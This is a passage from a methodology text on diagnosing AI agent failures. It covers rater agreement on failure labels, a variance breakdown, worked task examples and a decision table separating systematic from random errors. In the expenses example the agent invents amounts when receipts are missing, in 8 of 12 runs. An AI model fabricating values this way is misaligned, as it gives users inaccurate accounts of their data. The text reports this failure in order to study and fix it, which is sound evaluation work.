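An evaluator with only rater A's labels would conclude that 75% of failure pairs repeat, and one with only rater B's would get 38%. Comparing labels from different raters gives 25%. The overall kappa of 0.40 doesn't show that the raters agreed completely on one task and never on another.

The label "wrong plan" causes most of the disagreement between raters. Rater A used it for nine failures and rater B for two. To measure the variation in this label, we can score it as 1 and every other label as 0, then divide up the squared deviations from the overall average. Differences between raters account for 43% of the variation. Of this, 21 percentage points arise because one rater used the label more often, and 22 because the gap between raters varied by task. The task accounts for another 26% of the variation and the run for 26%, with 5%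 left over.

The expenses task is the clearest example. The agent made up an amount whenever a receipt was missing. The evaluator builds six similar tasks, three with a missing record and three with a complete one, and runs each four times. The agent invents a value in 8 of the 12 runs with a missing record and in none of the 12 with a complete one. The error is systematic when a required record is missing, and a repair should address that condition.

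On the migration task, the raters agreed and the errors differed from run to run, so the evaluator treats the errors as random under these conditions. But only one of the five valid runs succeeded. A majority vote would therefore probably choose a wrong result, and checks between steps would be more useful.

In the refund failures, the agent never compared the order date with the return deadline. Rater A blamed the plan and rater B saw a skipped step, but they seem to have been describing the same error. The evaluator now reserves "skipped" for steps that the agent had planned. None of the four plans included the comparison, so two new raters choose "wrong plan" each time. On the sibling tasks, however, the agent makes the comparison in 11 of 12 runs. The evaluator rechecks the original task and finds that its policy page didn't show the deadline, which means the failure was systematic but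 caused by a fault in the task.

On the scheduling task, rater A's labels suggest that the agent repeated its error, but rater B's do not. Because A also relied heavily on "wrong plan" elsewhere, the evaluator asks a third rater, who agrees with B on three of the four failures, so the errors probably varied. If these judgments are right, the agent repeated its error in all pairs for two tasks and in none for the other two. The true repetition rate was therefore 50%, and none of the three match rates was close to that.

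### From patterns to decisions

Before reading the results, the evaluator should decide how much agreement and repetition to require. The evaluator should also report the number of runs behind each verdict. The conclusions below apply only to the conditions the evaluator tested.

| Do raters agree on each run? | Does the label repeat across runs? | Does the error recur on sibling tasks? | Conclusion | What to do next |
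|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Often, and rarely without the trigger | Systematic under the named trigger | Change the model, prompt or tools, then run new siblings |
| Yes | Yes | Often, with or without the trigger | A general tendency; the proposed trigger is probably wrong | Look for another cause before repairing anything |
| Yes | Yes | Sometimes | A tendency with an uncertain rate | Run more attempts and weigh the harm against the cost of a repair |
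| Yes | Yes | No | Systematic on this task only | Check the task and its tests, then look for a missing condition |
| Yes | No | Not tested | Random under these conditions, unless the trigger arises only in some runs | Add checks, or retry if a success is easy to recognise |
| No, but each rater is consistent | Yes, under different names | Not tested | Perhaps one error with two names, or two fixed habits | Clarify the definitions and use new raters |
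| No | For one rater only | Not tested | Possibly that rater's habit | Compare the rater's labels on other tasks and add a third rater |
| No | No | Not tested | Nothing about the agent yet | Agree on the origin, merge unclear labels or compare the actions directly |
| Yes | Yes, on nearly every task | Not tested | The label may be too broad, or the raters may share a habit | Split the label and have a new rater code a random sample |
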